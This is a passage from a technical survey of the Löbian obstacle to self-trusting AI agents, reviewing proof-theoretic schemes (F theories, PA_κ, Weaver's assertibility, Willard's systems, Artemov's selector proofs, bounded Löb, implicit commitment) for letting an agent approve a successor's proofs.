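The model gives a probability for each observation the successor might make. It also gives a probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, for instance because someone tampers with the computer, so that the successor's program no longer determines what happens. Suppose this has probability 0.1 and that the outcome is then worth 0.2. Otherwise the successor sees a red or a green light, each with probability 0.45. Its default action, or fallback, is worth 0.5 after a red light and 0.7 after a green one. If the successor always followed its fallback, installing it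 would be worth

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Suppose the parent's own fallback is worth 0.5. To justify the rewrite, the parent then needs only the soundness schema for the successor's proofs that an action is at least as good as its fallback.

To bring such claims within reach of the F theories, Fallenstein and Soares divide utility into time steps. Step t contributes a value between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. The claim that an action is at least as good as the fallback is then equivalent to this one:

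For all N and N′, the action's weighted value over the first N steps, plus all the weight remaining after step N, is at least the fallback's weighted value over the first N′ steps.

If a program can compute the weights, their sum and the values exactly as fractions, each case of the claim is a finite calculation, so the claim is Π1. An agent that uses Fₙ can then trust a successor's proof of the claim in Fₙ₊₁, and that successor can trust its own successor in the same way.

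Discounting also prevents procrastination. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a step is worth 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. The fallback turns the lamp on at once. A plan that leaves the lamp off forever gains nothing in its first two steps and can gain at most 1/4 after that, while the fallback gains 1/2 in its first step. The claim that the plan is at least as good as the fallback is a Π1 sentence with a simple counterexample, so no F theory proves it.

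This does not help an agent that is indifferent to when the lamp comes on. Fallenstein and Soares call the result a partial solution.

Both lists achieve unending trust, though the F theories do so only for Π1 claims. Both fall short of the other aims in an odd way. If an agent using F₀ learns that F₁ proves a Π1 sentence A(n) for every n, it can conclude that A(n) holds for every n. It cannot conclude this from learning that F₀ proves A(n) for every n. The agent can therefore trust an outside prover that uses the weaker F₁, but not itself or an outside prover that uses F₀. An agent using the D theories has the same limitation, though it can trust the weaker theory on every arithmetical sentence.

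### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein had earlier found a way for parent and successor to use the same theory. He called it parametric polymorphism, after the programming language feature that lets one piece of code work for many types of data. The theory contains a constant κ that stands for an unspecified whole number.

The 2012 post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* introduces the idea with a game. In each round, an opponent shows the player a program. The player can stop and keep the score so far, accept the program, or self-destruct, which is the worst outcome. Accepting doubles the score, but the accepted program then makes the next decision in the player's place. The player should therefore accept only programs that never self-destruct and that accept only programs meeting the same condition.

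We can count how many steps such a guarantee covers. Every program is safe for 0 steps. A program is safe for n + 1 steps if it never self-destructs and accepts only programs that are safe for n steps.

The first version of the proof had a gap, which a reader found. It put the expression κ − 1 where only the numeral for a definite number could go. The problem disappears if the step from κ to κ − 1 is part of the axioms. Let PA_κ be PA with the constant κ and, for each formula φ(x), the axiom

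κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in PA_κ itself. There is also a uniform version for formulas with further variables. In words, if κ is not 0 and PA_κ proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1.

All the theorems of PA_κ are true, whatever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number:

1. Let κ be 0. Then κ > 0 is false, so the extra axioms are trivially true. The axioms of PA are true too, so all theorems are true when κ is 0.
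2. Suppose all theorems are true when κ is n. Then whenever PA_κ proves φ(κ), φ(n) is true.
3. Now let κ be n + 1. The extra axiom states that if PA_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true. This is what step 2 established, so all the axioms are true, and hence all the theorems.

ZF can carry out this induction because it can define truth for arithmetical formulas, so it proves that PA_κ is sound. Proving that PA_κ is consistent requires much less. Replacing κ with 0 throughout any proof in PA_κ turns the extra axioms into sentences that begin "if 0 > 0", which PA proves immediately, so the result converts into a proof in PA. PRA can formalise this argument, so it proves Con(PA) → Con(PA_κ). PA_κ is also a conservative extension of PA for all sentences that do not contain κ.

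The condition κ > 0 keeps PA_κ from proving its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Taking φ to be 0 = 1 shows that PA_κ proves "if κ > 0, then PA_κ is consistent". To conclude that it is consistent, PA_κ would also have to prove κ > 0. One can add κ > 0 as an axiom, but the axioms that express trust must still refer to proofs in the original PA_κ. If they covered proofs in the enlarged theory, that theory would be inconsistent.

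Now consider a player that never self-destructs. It searches the theorems of PA_κ up to some limit, accepts a program p if it finds the theorem "p is safe for κ steps", and otherwise stops. PA_κ proves that this player is itself safe for κ steps:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Suppose κ > 0.
2. If the player accepts p, then PA_κ proves that p is safe for κ steps.
3. By the trust axiom, p is safe for κ − 1 steps.
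4. So the player never self-destructs and accepts only programs that are safe for κ − 1 steps, which makes it safe for κ steps.

The player will therefore accept a copy of itself, provided its search goes far enough to find this short proof. The proof doesn't depend on the search limit, so it also applies to a copy that searches longer. The theorems are true for every value of κ, so a program that is provably safe for κ steps is safe for any number of steps.

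The method suits goals that one can count down in this way. If the goal G is only that someone eventually presses a button, G does not mention κ, and the axiom gives κ > 0 → (□G → G). The agent cannot prove κ > 0, so it cannot use this method to justify waiting. No sound theory can lead a series of agents to wait forever because they have proved that someone will press the button. If they all waited, no one would press it, and what they had proved would be false.

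PA_κ comes closer to the four aims than either list. The agent keeps the same theory through any number of handovers. It can use reports of proofs in that theory, whether from itself or from another machine, but each report lowers κ by one in the conclusion. If κ > 0, a report that a proof of φ(κ) exists gives the agent φ(κ − 1), whereas the written-out proof gives φ(κ). The agent can also use reports about general claims. If κ > 0, it can conclude from "PA_κ proves A(n) for every n" that A(n) holds for every n.

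The post calls its version of the theory "rather weak" because that version proves no more about ordinary arithmetic than PA with one added soundness schema. This seems a minor drawback, since one can start from a stronger theory one trusts instead of PA.

### Recognising a copy

In the comments on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Wei Dai proposed a simpler strategy for the game. His program accepts any program that it can prove equivalent to itself, such as an optimised version. He also suggested an agent that chooses one policy for itself and all its copies. This agent would not need a separate proof that a copy will behave well, because it evaluates each policy on the assumption that the copies follow it too.

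Yudkowsky replied that solutions of this type treat self-modification as a special case. An agent that builds a copy of itself out of transistors has acted on its environment, so the copy would not get the special treatment. He was also more interested in successors with more memory and faster processors, whose exact behaviour the parent cannot work out in advance. If the parent has to consider each of its successor's observations and actions separately, the successor must be far smaller than the parent. Yudkowsky therefore proposed the principle that a parent should reason about its successor's observations and actions only in general terms.

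Another commenter objected that recognising a copy doesn't require predicting it. In a version of the game with growing time limits, the first program cannot compute what most of its successors will do, but a program that accepts provable equivalents of itself still plays well. This addresses the point about prediction but doesn't show how an agent could approve a successor with a different policy, which PA_κ allows.

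### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver leaves the provability predicate alone and adds a second notion to the language. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect justification for asserting it, which need not be a proof in any fixed system. Write ■φ for "φ is assertible", as distinct from □φ, "φ is provable". The axioms include

- φ → ■φ, which Weaver calls capture,
- ■(φ → ψ) → (■φ → ■ψ),
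- ■(for all n, φ(n)) ↔ for all n, ■φ(n),

and similar ones for "and", "or" and "there is". The converse of capture, ■φ → φ, is missing. It would endorse every justification at once, including those that use it, and Weaver considers this circular. He also drops the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain ■.

With these restrictions, the liar paradox is harmless. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬■L. If L holds, then ■L holds by capture, but so does ¬■L. So L is false, and no contradiction follows. Adding ■L → L would produce one, because it would give ¬■L, which is equivalent to L.

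Let S be an extension of PA. The system S_■ adds the axioms for ■, together with an axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. By induction on the length of proofs, S_■ then proves that every one of its theorems is assertible:

□φ → ■φ.

S_■ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. As in the argument against the second aim, S_■ proves that, for every g, it has a proof of "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible. A universal claim is assertible if all its instances are, so the claim that no g codes such a proof, which is Con(S_■), is assertible too. S_■ can't derive Con(S_■) from this, because that would need the missing converse.

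Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that ■φ justifies any action that φ would justify. The last three aims now hold in a weakened form. When the agent learns that S_■ proves φ, from its own reasoning or from another machine, it obtains ■φ and may act. When it proves that each A(n) is provable, it obtains ■(for all n, A(n)). It also obtains ■φ if it has proved "φ or □φ" without knowing which holds. An agent that merely accepted □φ in place of φ could not act in that case.

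The axioms for ■ would all be true if every sentence were assertible, including 0 = 1. So if S is consistent, S_■ is too, because any model of S becomes a model of S_■ if ■ applies to every sentence. But this consistency proof gives an agent no reason to act on ■φ. Weaver provides one by proving that if S is sound and φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S_■ never proves ■φ, ■■φ, or φ preceded by any longer string of ■s.

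This theorem needs S to be sound, not just consistent. If S is PA + ¬Con(PA), S_■ proves that 0 = 1 is provable, so it proves ■(0 = 1), and the agent may take any action. A relative consistency proof for S therefore does not justify Weaver's rule, and the agent's designers need a proof from outside S that S is sound. ZF proves that PA is sound. For ZFC, Weaver expects that assuming inaccessible cardinals exist would be enough.

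### When Weaver's successor acts

So far this covers provers that report to the agent. A delegate is harder to handle, because Weaver's rule lets it act on a goal G with any number of marks in front. The parent can add one mark to whatever the delegate proves, but it doesn't know how many marks there will be.

Weaver therefore introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. The first agent acts only if it proves that the action implies G with κ₁ marks in front, which one can write ■^κ₁ G. The second agent needs ■^κ₂ G, and so on. The first agent can then approve the second:

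1. If the first agent builds the second, the second takes some action b.
2. The second agent has proved that if it takes b, then ■^κ₂ G.
3. Every theorem is assertible, so this implication is assertible.
4. By capture, it is also assertible that the second agent takes b.
5. So ■^κ₂ G is assertible, and this is ■^κ₁ G.

No ordinary numbers satisfy all the new axioms, since κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … would be an endless decreasing sequence. But a single proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, so adding them all to S creates no contradiction. Weaver calls the resulting system "admittedly nonstandard" and suggests thinking of κ₁ as some very large number.

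He assumes that both of his theorems about S_■ carry over to the system with the constants. In fact, the first theorem leads to a violation of the second:

1. For each number n, the new axioms imply κ₁ > n. PA can verify that they do so for every n.
2. By the first theorem, "κ₁ > n" is assertible for every n.
3. Since ■ passes through "for all", the sentence "for all n, κ₁ > n" is assertible.
4. That sentence implies κ₁ > κ₁, which is a contradiction. So the system proves ■(0 = 1).

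A contradiction implies ■^κ₂ G, so the system also proves ■^κ₁ G for any G. The first agent may therefore take any action, even cutting the cable when its goal is to light a lamp. As with PA + ¬Con(PA), this happens because the theory is ω-inconsistent, and the rule that takes ■ through "for all" turns this into an assertible contradiction.

Weaver also suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which avoids the problem by making that agent an assistant. Fallenstein's PA_κ, which does allow a delegate, also lowers a constant by one at each step, but its trust axiom applies only when κ > 0. This condition makes the axiom true and allows κ to be an ordinary number.

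## Can a system prove its own consistency in a weaker sense?

PA_κ proves its own consistency only on the condition that κ > 0. Some logicians have looked for systems that prove their own consistency unconditionally, either by weakening the arithmetic or by changing what the system has to prove. If this worked, an agent might be able to trust a successor that uses the same system.

### Arithmetic without multiplication

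Dan Willard worked on weakened arithmetics for about 25 years. In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001), he calls a system self-justifying if it is consistent and proves its own consistency.

We can easily make a system prove its own consistency by adding the axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one". The axiom can refer to itself by the same substitution that produced Gödel's sentence G. If the other axioms are those of PA, Gödel's second theorem implies that the enlarged system is inconsistent. Willard looked for axioms weak enough for the enlarged system to be consistent.

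Such a system has to violate one of the three conditions on the provability predicate. Condition 2 depends on joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ. If the code of a proof is its text read as one long number, the code of the joined proof is about as large as the product of the two codes. A system that does not prove that any two numbers have a product cannot show in general that the joined proof exists.

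Willard therefore treats addition and multiplication as relations. His systems can express "x plus y is z", but they need not prove that such a z exists for all x and y. Their basic operations include subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than their inputs. The systems still prove a version of every Π1 theorem of PA. For example, x + y = y + x becomes "if x plus y is z, then y plus x is z".

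Willard (2011) explains in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* that how much arithmetic a system can keep while proving its own consistency depends on the kind of proof its consistency statement covers. Some systems prove their consistency for ordinary proofs, which use modus ponens, but do not even prove that every number has a next number. Others prove that any two numbers have a sum, but their consistency statements cover only semantic tableaux, a method of proof without modus ponens.

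Several theorems leave little room for improvement. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1985 that no consistent extension of Q proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs, even though Q has no induction axioms. In 1994 Robert Solovay told Willard of a stronger result, which Solovay never published. It extends Pudlák's conclusion to every consistent system that proves that each number has a next number and whose relations for addition and multiplication obey the usual algebraic laws. Such a system can define a class of numbers that contains 0, contains the next number after each member, and has sums and products for all its members. One can then adapt Gödel's argument to the numbers in this class. Willard also showed, building on work by Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski, that natural systems in which products always exist cannot prove even their tableau consistency.

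Without multiplication, large numbers are hard to reach. Starting from 2 and squaring a hundred times gives 2^(2^100), so a system with multiplication has a short proof that this number exists. Doubling alone takes about 10³⁰ steps to reach it. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, argues that engineers do not need short proofs about such numbers, and that it matters more for a system to have some knowledge of its own consistency. But an agent also has to know that its programs finish. A system that does not prove that n² exists for every n cannot prove that a program that takes n² steps on input n always finishes.

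In return, one of Willard's systems proves □φ → φ for every φ of a form that corresponds to Σ1. An agent that uses this system could approve a successor that uses the same system to decide how to turn on a lamp, at least if the successor chooses from a fixed list of wirings. The guarantee is weaker for "never" claims. If the system proves that a controller never opens both valves, the agent can conclude only that the controller does not open them in the first x steps, for each x with at least two numbers above it. In PA, consistency is enough for "never" claims because PA can verify any counterexample, but Willard's system may be unable to show that the number coding this verification exists.

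The agent takes this trust as an axiom and does not derive it from anything more basic. Willard compares such axioms to an instinctive faith that falls short of a proof. We think the axiom is harmless because of a consistency proof from outside the system, which assumes that a much stronger system is consistent. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) describes a system that needs no such axiom, but by Pudlák's theorem it cannot extend Q either.

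### One derivation at a time

Sergei Artemov (2026) argues in *Provability of Consistency* that full PA can prove its own consistency if one states consistency as Hilbert did, as a claim about any given derivation. The idea goes back to *The Provability of Consistency* (2019).

Write C(n) for the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Con(PA) is the single sentence "for all x, C(x)". Artemov works instead with the endless list C(0), C(1), C(2), … and defines a function s for which PA proves

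for every x, s(x) codes a proof in PA of C(x).

*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) calls s a selector and counts s, together with PA's proof that s always works, as a proof of the whole list. The pair is a finite object that a program can check.

Given a derivation d, the selector writes a proof along these lines:

1. Find a number n that limits how complicated the formulas in d are.
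2. Write down a definition of truth for formulas up to that limit. PA has such a definition for each n, though it has none for all formulas at once.
3. Prove that every axiom in d is true in this sense and that the rules preserve truth, so every line of d is true.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it is not the last line of d.

Reading the last line would be quicker for any single derivation, but PA can prove, in one finite proof, that the selector's method works for every x.

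PA still cannot prove Con(PA). It would have to go from "for every x, PA proves C(x)" to "for every x, C(x)", which requires an instance of the uniform soundness schema for PA. If all the selected proofs used only a fixed finite set of PA's axioms, PA could make this step, because it proves that each finite part of itself is sound. PA would then prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out, so the selected proofs must use more and more of PA's axioms as the derivations get more complicated.

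### Does this answer Hilbert?

Artemov argues that Gödel's theorem has been misread. Hilbert asked about derivations that someone could write down, which have ordinary numbers as codes. In a non-standard model of PA, the "for all x" in Con(PA) also covers elements that code no real derivation, so Artemov considers Con(PA) a stronger claim than consistency. On this view, Gödel's theorem shows only that PA cannot prove the stronger claim.

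Artemov's standard for proving a general statement would apply well beyond consistency. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that PA also has a selector for Goodstein's theorem, so by this standard PA would prove that theorem after all, as a list of separate cases.

A much simpler selector verifies by computation that x does not code a contradiction or, if x does code one, derives C(x) from that contradiction. PA can prove that this selector always works, but that is not evidence of consistency. Artemov gives this example and excludes it because it does not come from a genuine informal proof. He adds that the usual approach also relies on informal judgement, since PA does prove a consistency sentence based on Rosser's trick, and logicians reject that sentence as unnatural. This is a fair reply, but it means that the case for consistency rests on the informal argument. That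 argument uses induction for formulas of unlimited complexity, which Voevodsky doubted and Hilbert's finitary methods do not include.

Gadsby does not take sides, but proves a result that shows how little the formal theorem contains. For theories T and W, a weak base theory proves that these two statements are equivalent:

- For every x, T proves that x does not code a contradiction in W.
- If T is consistent, then W is consistent.

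To see why, suppose that T is consistent and some x codes a contradiction in W. T can prove this by computation, so it cannot also prove that x does not code one, and the first statement is false. Conversely, suppose that W is consistent if T is. If x does not code a contradiction in W, T proves this by computation. If x does code one, then W is inconsistent, so T is too, and T proves everything, including that x does not code a contradiction.

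A selector proof of consistency therefore establishes the same thing as a conditional consistency proof. When T and W are both PA, it is equivalent to Con(PA) → Con(PA), a tautology. The equivalence also explains why PA has no selector proof for the consistency of PA + Con(PA), as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed in 2019.

### What an agent can vouch for

An agent that uses S can vouch for any finished proof. For each number p and each sentence φ, S proves

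if p codes a proof of φ in S, then φ.

For each number p, S proves the sentence "if p codes an S-proof of φ, then φ". If p does code such a proof, S proves φ, and if it does not, S verifies that by computation. S can even prove that it proves all these sentences. But it cannot in general prove the single sentence that covers every p at once, Prov_S(⌜φ⌝) → φ, because by Löb's theorem S proves that sentence only if it proves φ.

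This is enough for an assistant, but not for a delegate, which acts on proofs the agent has not seen. Artemov claims his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI, but the result gives a parent no new way to approve a delegate.

### Contradictions shorter than n

A parent may not need to rule out every contradiction if its successor can only write short proofs. Let Con_S(n) state that S has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols. If S is consistent, it proves Con_S(n) for each n, by a proof that checks every string of at most n symbols. The length of such a proof grows exponentially with n, because the number of strings does.

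Pudlák found much shorter proofs, whose length is at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. They cannot be arbitrarily short. Chow reports a lower bound of n^ε for some ε > 0. As *Incompleteness in the finite domain* explains, the proof of this bound adapts Gödel's argument:

1. Let Gₙ state that no proof of Gₙ in S has at most n symbols.
2. If S had a proof of Gₙ with at most n symbols, it could verify this by computation and so refute Gₙ. A consistent S therefore has no such proof.
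3. For some m not too much larger than n, S has a short proof that Con_S(m) implies Gₙ.
4. A very short proof of Con_S(m) would therefore give a proof of Gₙ with at most n symbols, which step 2 rules out.

Suppose parent and successor both use S. The successor will run for a billion steps and write at most one symbol per step, so its proofs have at most 10⁹ symbols. Its goal is to keep a controller from opening both valves during the next million steps. Assume that if an action led to a violation, S could prove this with at most 1,000 symbols per controller step, or 10⁹ in total. Combining that proof with the successor's proof that the same action is safe would give a contradiction of slightly more than 2 × 10⁹ symbols. So if the parent proves Con_S(3 × 10⁹), it can approve the successor, whatever inputs the successor receives.

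With an alphabet of 50 symbols, checking every string would take more than 50^(3 × 10⁹) steps, a number with about 5.1 billion digits. If a proof of length n² exists, it has 9 × 10¹⁸ symbols and would take the parent 285 years at a billion symbols a second. If a proof of length 100n exists, it would take five minutes. We cannot tell which of these is closer to the truth just from knowing that the length is polynomial.

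The successor may build a successor of its own. If the proofs have length n², a parent that can write 10¹⁸ symbols can prove Con_S(10⁹). A successor that can write 10⁹ symbols can prove Con_S(n) only up to about n = 32,000, and the next agent only up to about 180. The agents all use the same system, but each must use shorter proofs than its parent. The lower bound of n^ε does not show that this is unavoidable, since ε may be less than 1.

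### When a stronger successor has short proofs

If the successor uses S + Con(S) and this system is consistent, then for each n, S still proves that the system has no contradiction of at most n symbols. But the proofs described in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) formalise a brute-force search, and their length is exponential in n. Pudlák conjectures that no proofs of polynomial length exist. If he is right, limiting the length of contradictions does not let a parent use short proofs to approve a successor that assumes the parent's consistency.

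A sceptic who accepts only a weak system such as PRA may want a proof in that system that PA has no short contradictions. Pudlák and others conjecture that the length of such proofs grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the contradictions they rule out. If so, as Chow points out, any proof we could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. She might reasonably keep looking for longer ones.

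The prospects are better when the parent has a conditional consistency proof. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, considers a true sentence φ and asks when S has short proofs that S + φ has no short contradiction. If S has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences, it is enough that a weak theory proves Con(S) → Con(S + φ):

1. For systems of this kind, the conditional proof guarantees an interpretation of S + φ in S.
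2. The interpretation turns a contradiction of n symbols in S + φ into one of at most p(n) symbols in S, where p is a polynomial.
3. S has a proof of polynomial length that it has no contradiction of at most p(n) symbols.
4. So S has a proof of polynomial length that S + φ has no contradiction of at most n symbols.

Under the rule for acting, a conditional proof was useless because S could not prove the premise Con(S). Here S needs only a bounded version of that premise, which it can prove. A parent can therefore use a conditional proof to approve a successor with a limited running time and a goal with a deadline.

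PA has infinitely many axioms, so Monroe's theorem does not cover it. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) proves a similar result for PA extended with "slow consistency", a weaker relative of Con(PA) that PA does not prove either. PA has polynomial-length proofs that this extension has no short contradiction. Gadsby describes a conditional proof for a related extension, so this case fits the same pattern.

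Monroe conjectures that a conditional proof is also necessary, so that without one, S has no proofs of polynomial length. Pudlák's conjecture would be the special case where φ is Con(S). Nobody has proved a lower bound of this kind for any sound theory S that Monroe considers. Such a proof would show that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, so it is unlikely to come soon.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

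□ₖφ means that φ has a proof in S with at most k symbols. For any fixed k and φ, S proves □ₖφ → φ. If such a proof exists, S proves φ, and if none exists, S can prove that by checking every string of at most k symbols. A length limit thus seems to remove the obstacle, although the check itself may take far more than k symbols. For this reason, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, distinguish a failed search from a proof of that failure that fits within the same limit.

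A parent would rather have one short argument that covers every limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows what such an argument would imply. Let p(k) be a formula about k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If S proves

for every k, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number K such that S proves p(k) for every k greater than K.

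The proof follows Löb's original one and counts symbols along the way. It can fit within the limit because most of the argument is the same for every k, so S can prove that part once and then substitute a particular number. Writing k takes about as many symbols as it has digits. For k = 10¹², that is 13 digits, so the proof can be far shorter than the limit of a trillion symbols.

Let p(k) be the claim that cutting the lamp's cable turns the lamp on, which does not depend on k. If the parent had a single argument that every successor with a length limit is right about this action, S would prove that cutting the cable turns the lamp on. The parent can still prove, separately for each k, that if S proves the claim within length k, then the claim is true, but these proofs are not short. Because S refutes the claim, proving this implication amounts to proving that S has no contradictions up to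 about length k, so the lower bound on proofs of bounded consistency applies.

Critch's own application is a game between two programs that can read each other's code. Each program can cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program called FairBotₖ cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other once k is large enough. This follows from the bounded theorem, because FairBotₖ's code guarantees that if there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, then they do. The copies can seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other, and Critch reports that everyone he had seen asked about this gave the wrong answer at first.

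The same theorem can also lead programs to defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Although this program looks more generous than FairBotₖ, two copies of it defect against each other for large k, because a proof that they defect would make them defect.

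We still don't know how large k has to be. Levine (2026) lists a related open problem in *Math for AI safety*: given a proof of □P → P with k symbols, how many symbols does the shortest proof of P need? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would let us calculate when Löb's theorem affects a real program.

### Redefining provability

Gödel's theorem depends on how a system describes its own proofs, so *Relativized Definitions as a Method to Sidestep the Löbian Obstacle* proposes replacing the provability predicate with another that applies to the same sentences. The simplest example is "x is provable and x is not 0 = 1". If a system S is consistent, this predicate is true of exactly the theorems of S, and S trivially proves that it is false of 0 = 1.

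The new predicate does not help with cutting the cable. "Cutting the cable works" is false, but it is not the sentence 0 = 1, so S still cannot prove that this claim has no proof. Rosser's version does better because it counts a sentence as provable only if the sentence has a proof and its negation has none with a smaller code. S can show that the claim about the cable is not provable in this sense by refuting it and checking that no proof of it has a smaller code than the refutation.

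However, no predicate of this kind can give a parent everything it needs. Suppose □* is true of exactly the theorems of S, and let A be the true sentence "every theorem of S satisfies □*".

1. Suppose S proves □*¬A → ¬A.
2. Then S + A proves that ¬A does not satisfy □*.
3. By A, every theorem of S satisfies □*. So S + A proves that ¬A is not a theorem of S.
4. This means that S + A proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so S proves ¬A, which is false.

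So if S is sound, it cannot prove the new version of the soundness schema for every sentence. For the two predicates above, Con(S) can replace A. The parent then cannot approve a successor that might wire a lamp to a search for a contradiction in S, because it cannot rule out that the successor would "prove" that this wiring works.

*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* mentions another kind of redefinition, found by Solomon Feferman. He described the axioms of PA by an unusual formula, and PA proves the consistency sentence built from that formula. But the formula is not Σ1, so a successor could not in general establish that something is an axiom in this sense just by running a check. Even if the parent trusted proofs of this kind, it would still have to show that the successor's proofs qualify.

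*Relativized Definitions* describes a more ambitious construction that would build induction up to ε₀ into the definition of a proof. Its author has not formalised the construction and suspects that a step involving ordinal multiplication may fail. Even if the construction works, the argument about A applies to it.

### Changing the axioms of belief

One can also describe an agent by axioms for knowledge and belief instead of by a formal system. Write Bφ for "the agent believes φ". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the standard axioms become inconsistent if the agent can consider sentences about its own beliefs. The usual logic of belief assumes ¬B⊥, meaning that the agent never believes a contradiction, and that the agent believes every theorem of the logic. The agent therefore believes ¬B⊥, which is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. Löb's theorem holds in this logic,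 so the agent believes ⊥, which contradicts the assumption ¬B⊥.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics with weaker axioms to avoid this. In the analysis of the standard logics, Löb's theorem depends on positive introspection, the axiom Bφ → BBφ, and its counterpart for knowledge. Without this axiom, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails. But removing it is not enough to save a logic of knowledge in which everything known is true:

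1. Let G be a sentence equivalent to ¬KG.
2. If KG, then G is true, and so ¬KG. This is a contradiction, so ¬KG.
3. By the equivalence, G. This is now a theorem, so the agent knows it, which gives KG and contradicts step 2.

This argument does not use positive introspection, so to avoid the contradiction one has to give up the axiom that knowledge is true, the rule that the agent knows every theorem, or self-reference.

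A logic of belief can keep ¬B⊥ and drop positive introspection. But if an agent's beliefs are the theorems of a system like PA, positive introspection is condition 3 on the provability predicate, so the agent has it even if its designers don't list it as an axiom. An agent without positive introspection must sometimes be unable to verify that one of its own proofs is correct. It might still verify everything a simple controller does, and so trust its own proofs that the controller never opens both valves. But it could not always do this for a controller that contains a copy of its own reasoner, and it would have to judge such a controller when building a successor.

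## What could justify adopting a stronger system without a proof?

An agent that uses PA may want to move to PA + Con(PA), and an agent that uses ZFC may want to add the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists. Neither can justify the move with a conditional consistency proof, because no such proof exists for a system of greater consistency strength. Mathematicians still make such moves, and many think they have good reasons.

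One way to test a reason for adopting a system is to see whether it applies equally well to PA + ¬Con(PA). That system proves that PA is inconsistent, yet when its user wires a lamp to light if a search finds a contradiction in PA, the lamp stays dark. A reason that applies equally well to this system may support believing that a system is consistent, but not believing everything it proves.

### What accepting a system commits one to

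Many logicians hold that anyone who accepts PA ought to accept Con(PA) too. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, calls this the implicit commitment thesis. In his version, accepting a system S commits a person to statements that express the soundness of S, and then to the soundness of the enlarged system, and so on. The commitment is implicit because S does not prove these statements. For PA, the natural argument runs as follows:

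1. A person accepts PA, so she relies on its theorems as truths about numbers.
2. She therefore thinks that all the axioms of PA are true.
3. By the same induction on proofs that ZFC uses for Con(PA), all the theorems of PA are true, so 0 = 1 is not one of them.

For step 1, Halbach distinguishes using a system from mentioning it. An algebraist who studies the axioms for groups does not accept them in this sense, because she does not claim they are true of anything in particular. The same goes for a logician who studies PA + ¬Con(PA) as a description of a non-standard model.

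Steps 2 and 3 need a definition of truth, which PA lacks. The person therefore needs a new predicate for truth, axioms for how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts, and induction for formulas that contain the new predicate. PA with these additions proves that PA is sound. The same method works for other systems whose axioms fall under finitely many schemes. So the argument is correct, but its conclusion follows from PA together with a theory of truth, and someone could accept PA without accepting that theory.

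One defender of the thesis, Solomon Feferman, simply described the acceptability of the stronger systems as "implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Another, Leon Horsten (2021), replies that working in S at all presupposes that S is sound, so a person may be entitled to believe Con(S) without a soundness proof. Halbach, who would not accept this argument in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam, objects that soundness proofs are not trivial and that people have made bad mistakes even in writing down the rules of a logic.

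Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai (2022) start from someone who is justified in believing S, and try to reach the soundness schema without a truth predicate. In outline, they need two principles. Accepting one set of axioms carries the same commitments as accepting another if the two provably have the same theorems. And if φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are provably all axioms, accepting them commits a person to "for every x, φ(x)". The schema then follows:

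1. For each number p, S proves "if p codes a proof of φ in S, then φ".
2. Adding all these sentences to S as axioms provably leaves its theorems unchanged.
3. By the two principles, accepting S commits a person to "for every p, if p codes a proof of φ in S, then φ".
4. This is the same as Prov_S(⌜φ⌝) → φ.

The argument depends mainly on the second principle, which resembles the coherent general belief that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. Weaver showed that no consistent system can have that belief about its own theorems. The principle doesn't contradict Weaver's result, because the person ends up with a stronger system than she started with. But anyone who doubts that accepting S leads to accepting more than S proves will doubt this principle too.

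The thesis leads to a contradiction when applied to PA + ¬Con(PA), because if that system is consistent then so is PA, which the axiom ¬Con(PA) denies. The thesis therefore gives a person who is still choosing a system a reason to avoid this one, which a conditional consistency proof does not. But an agent that already uses the system would add the consistency statement, end up with an inconsistent system, and might then cut the lamp's cable. If S is sound, the soundness schema for S is true, and an agent that adds it gains only true theorems. However, the thesis gives no reason to think that S is sound.

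### Accepting a system and nothing more

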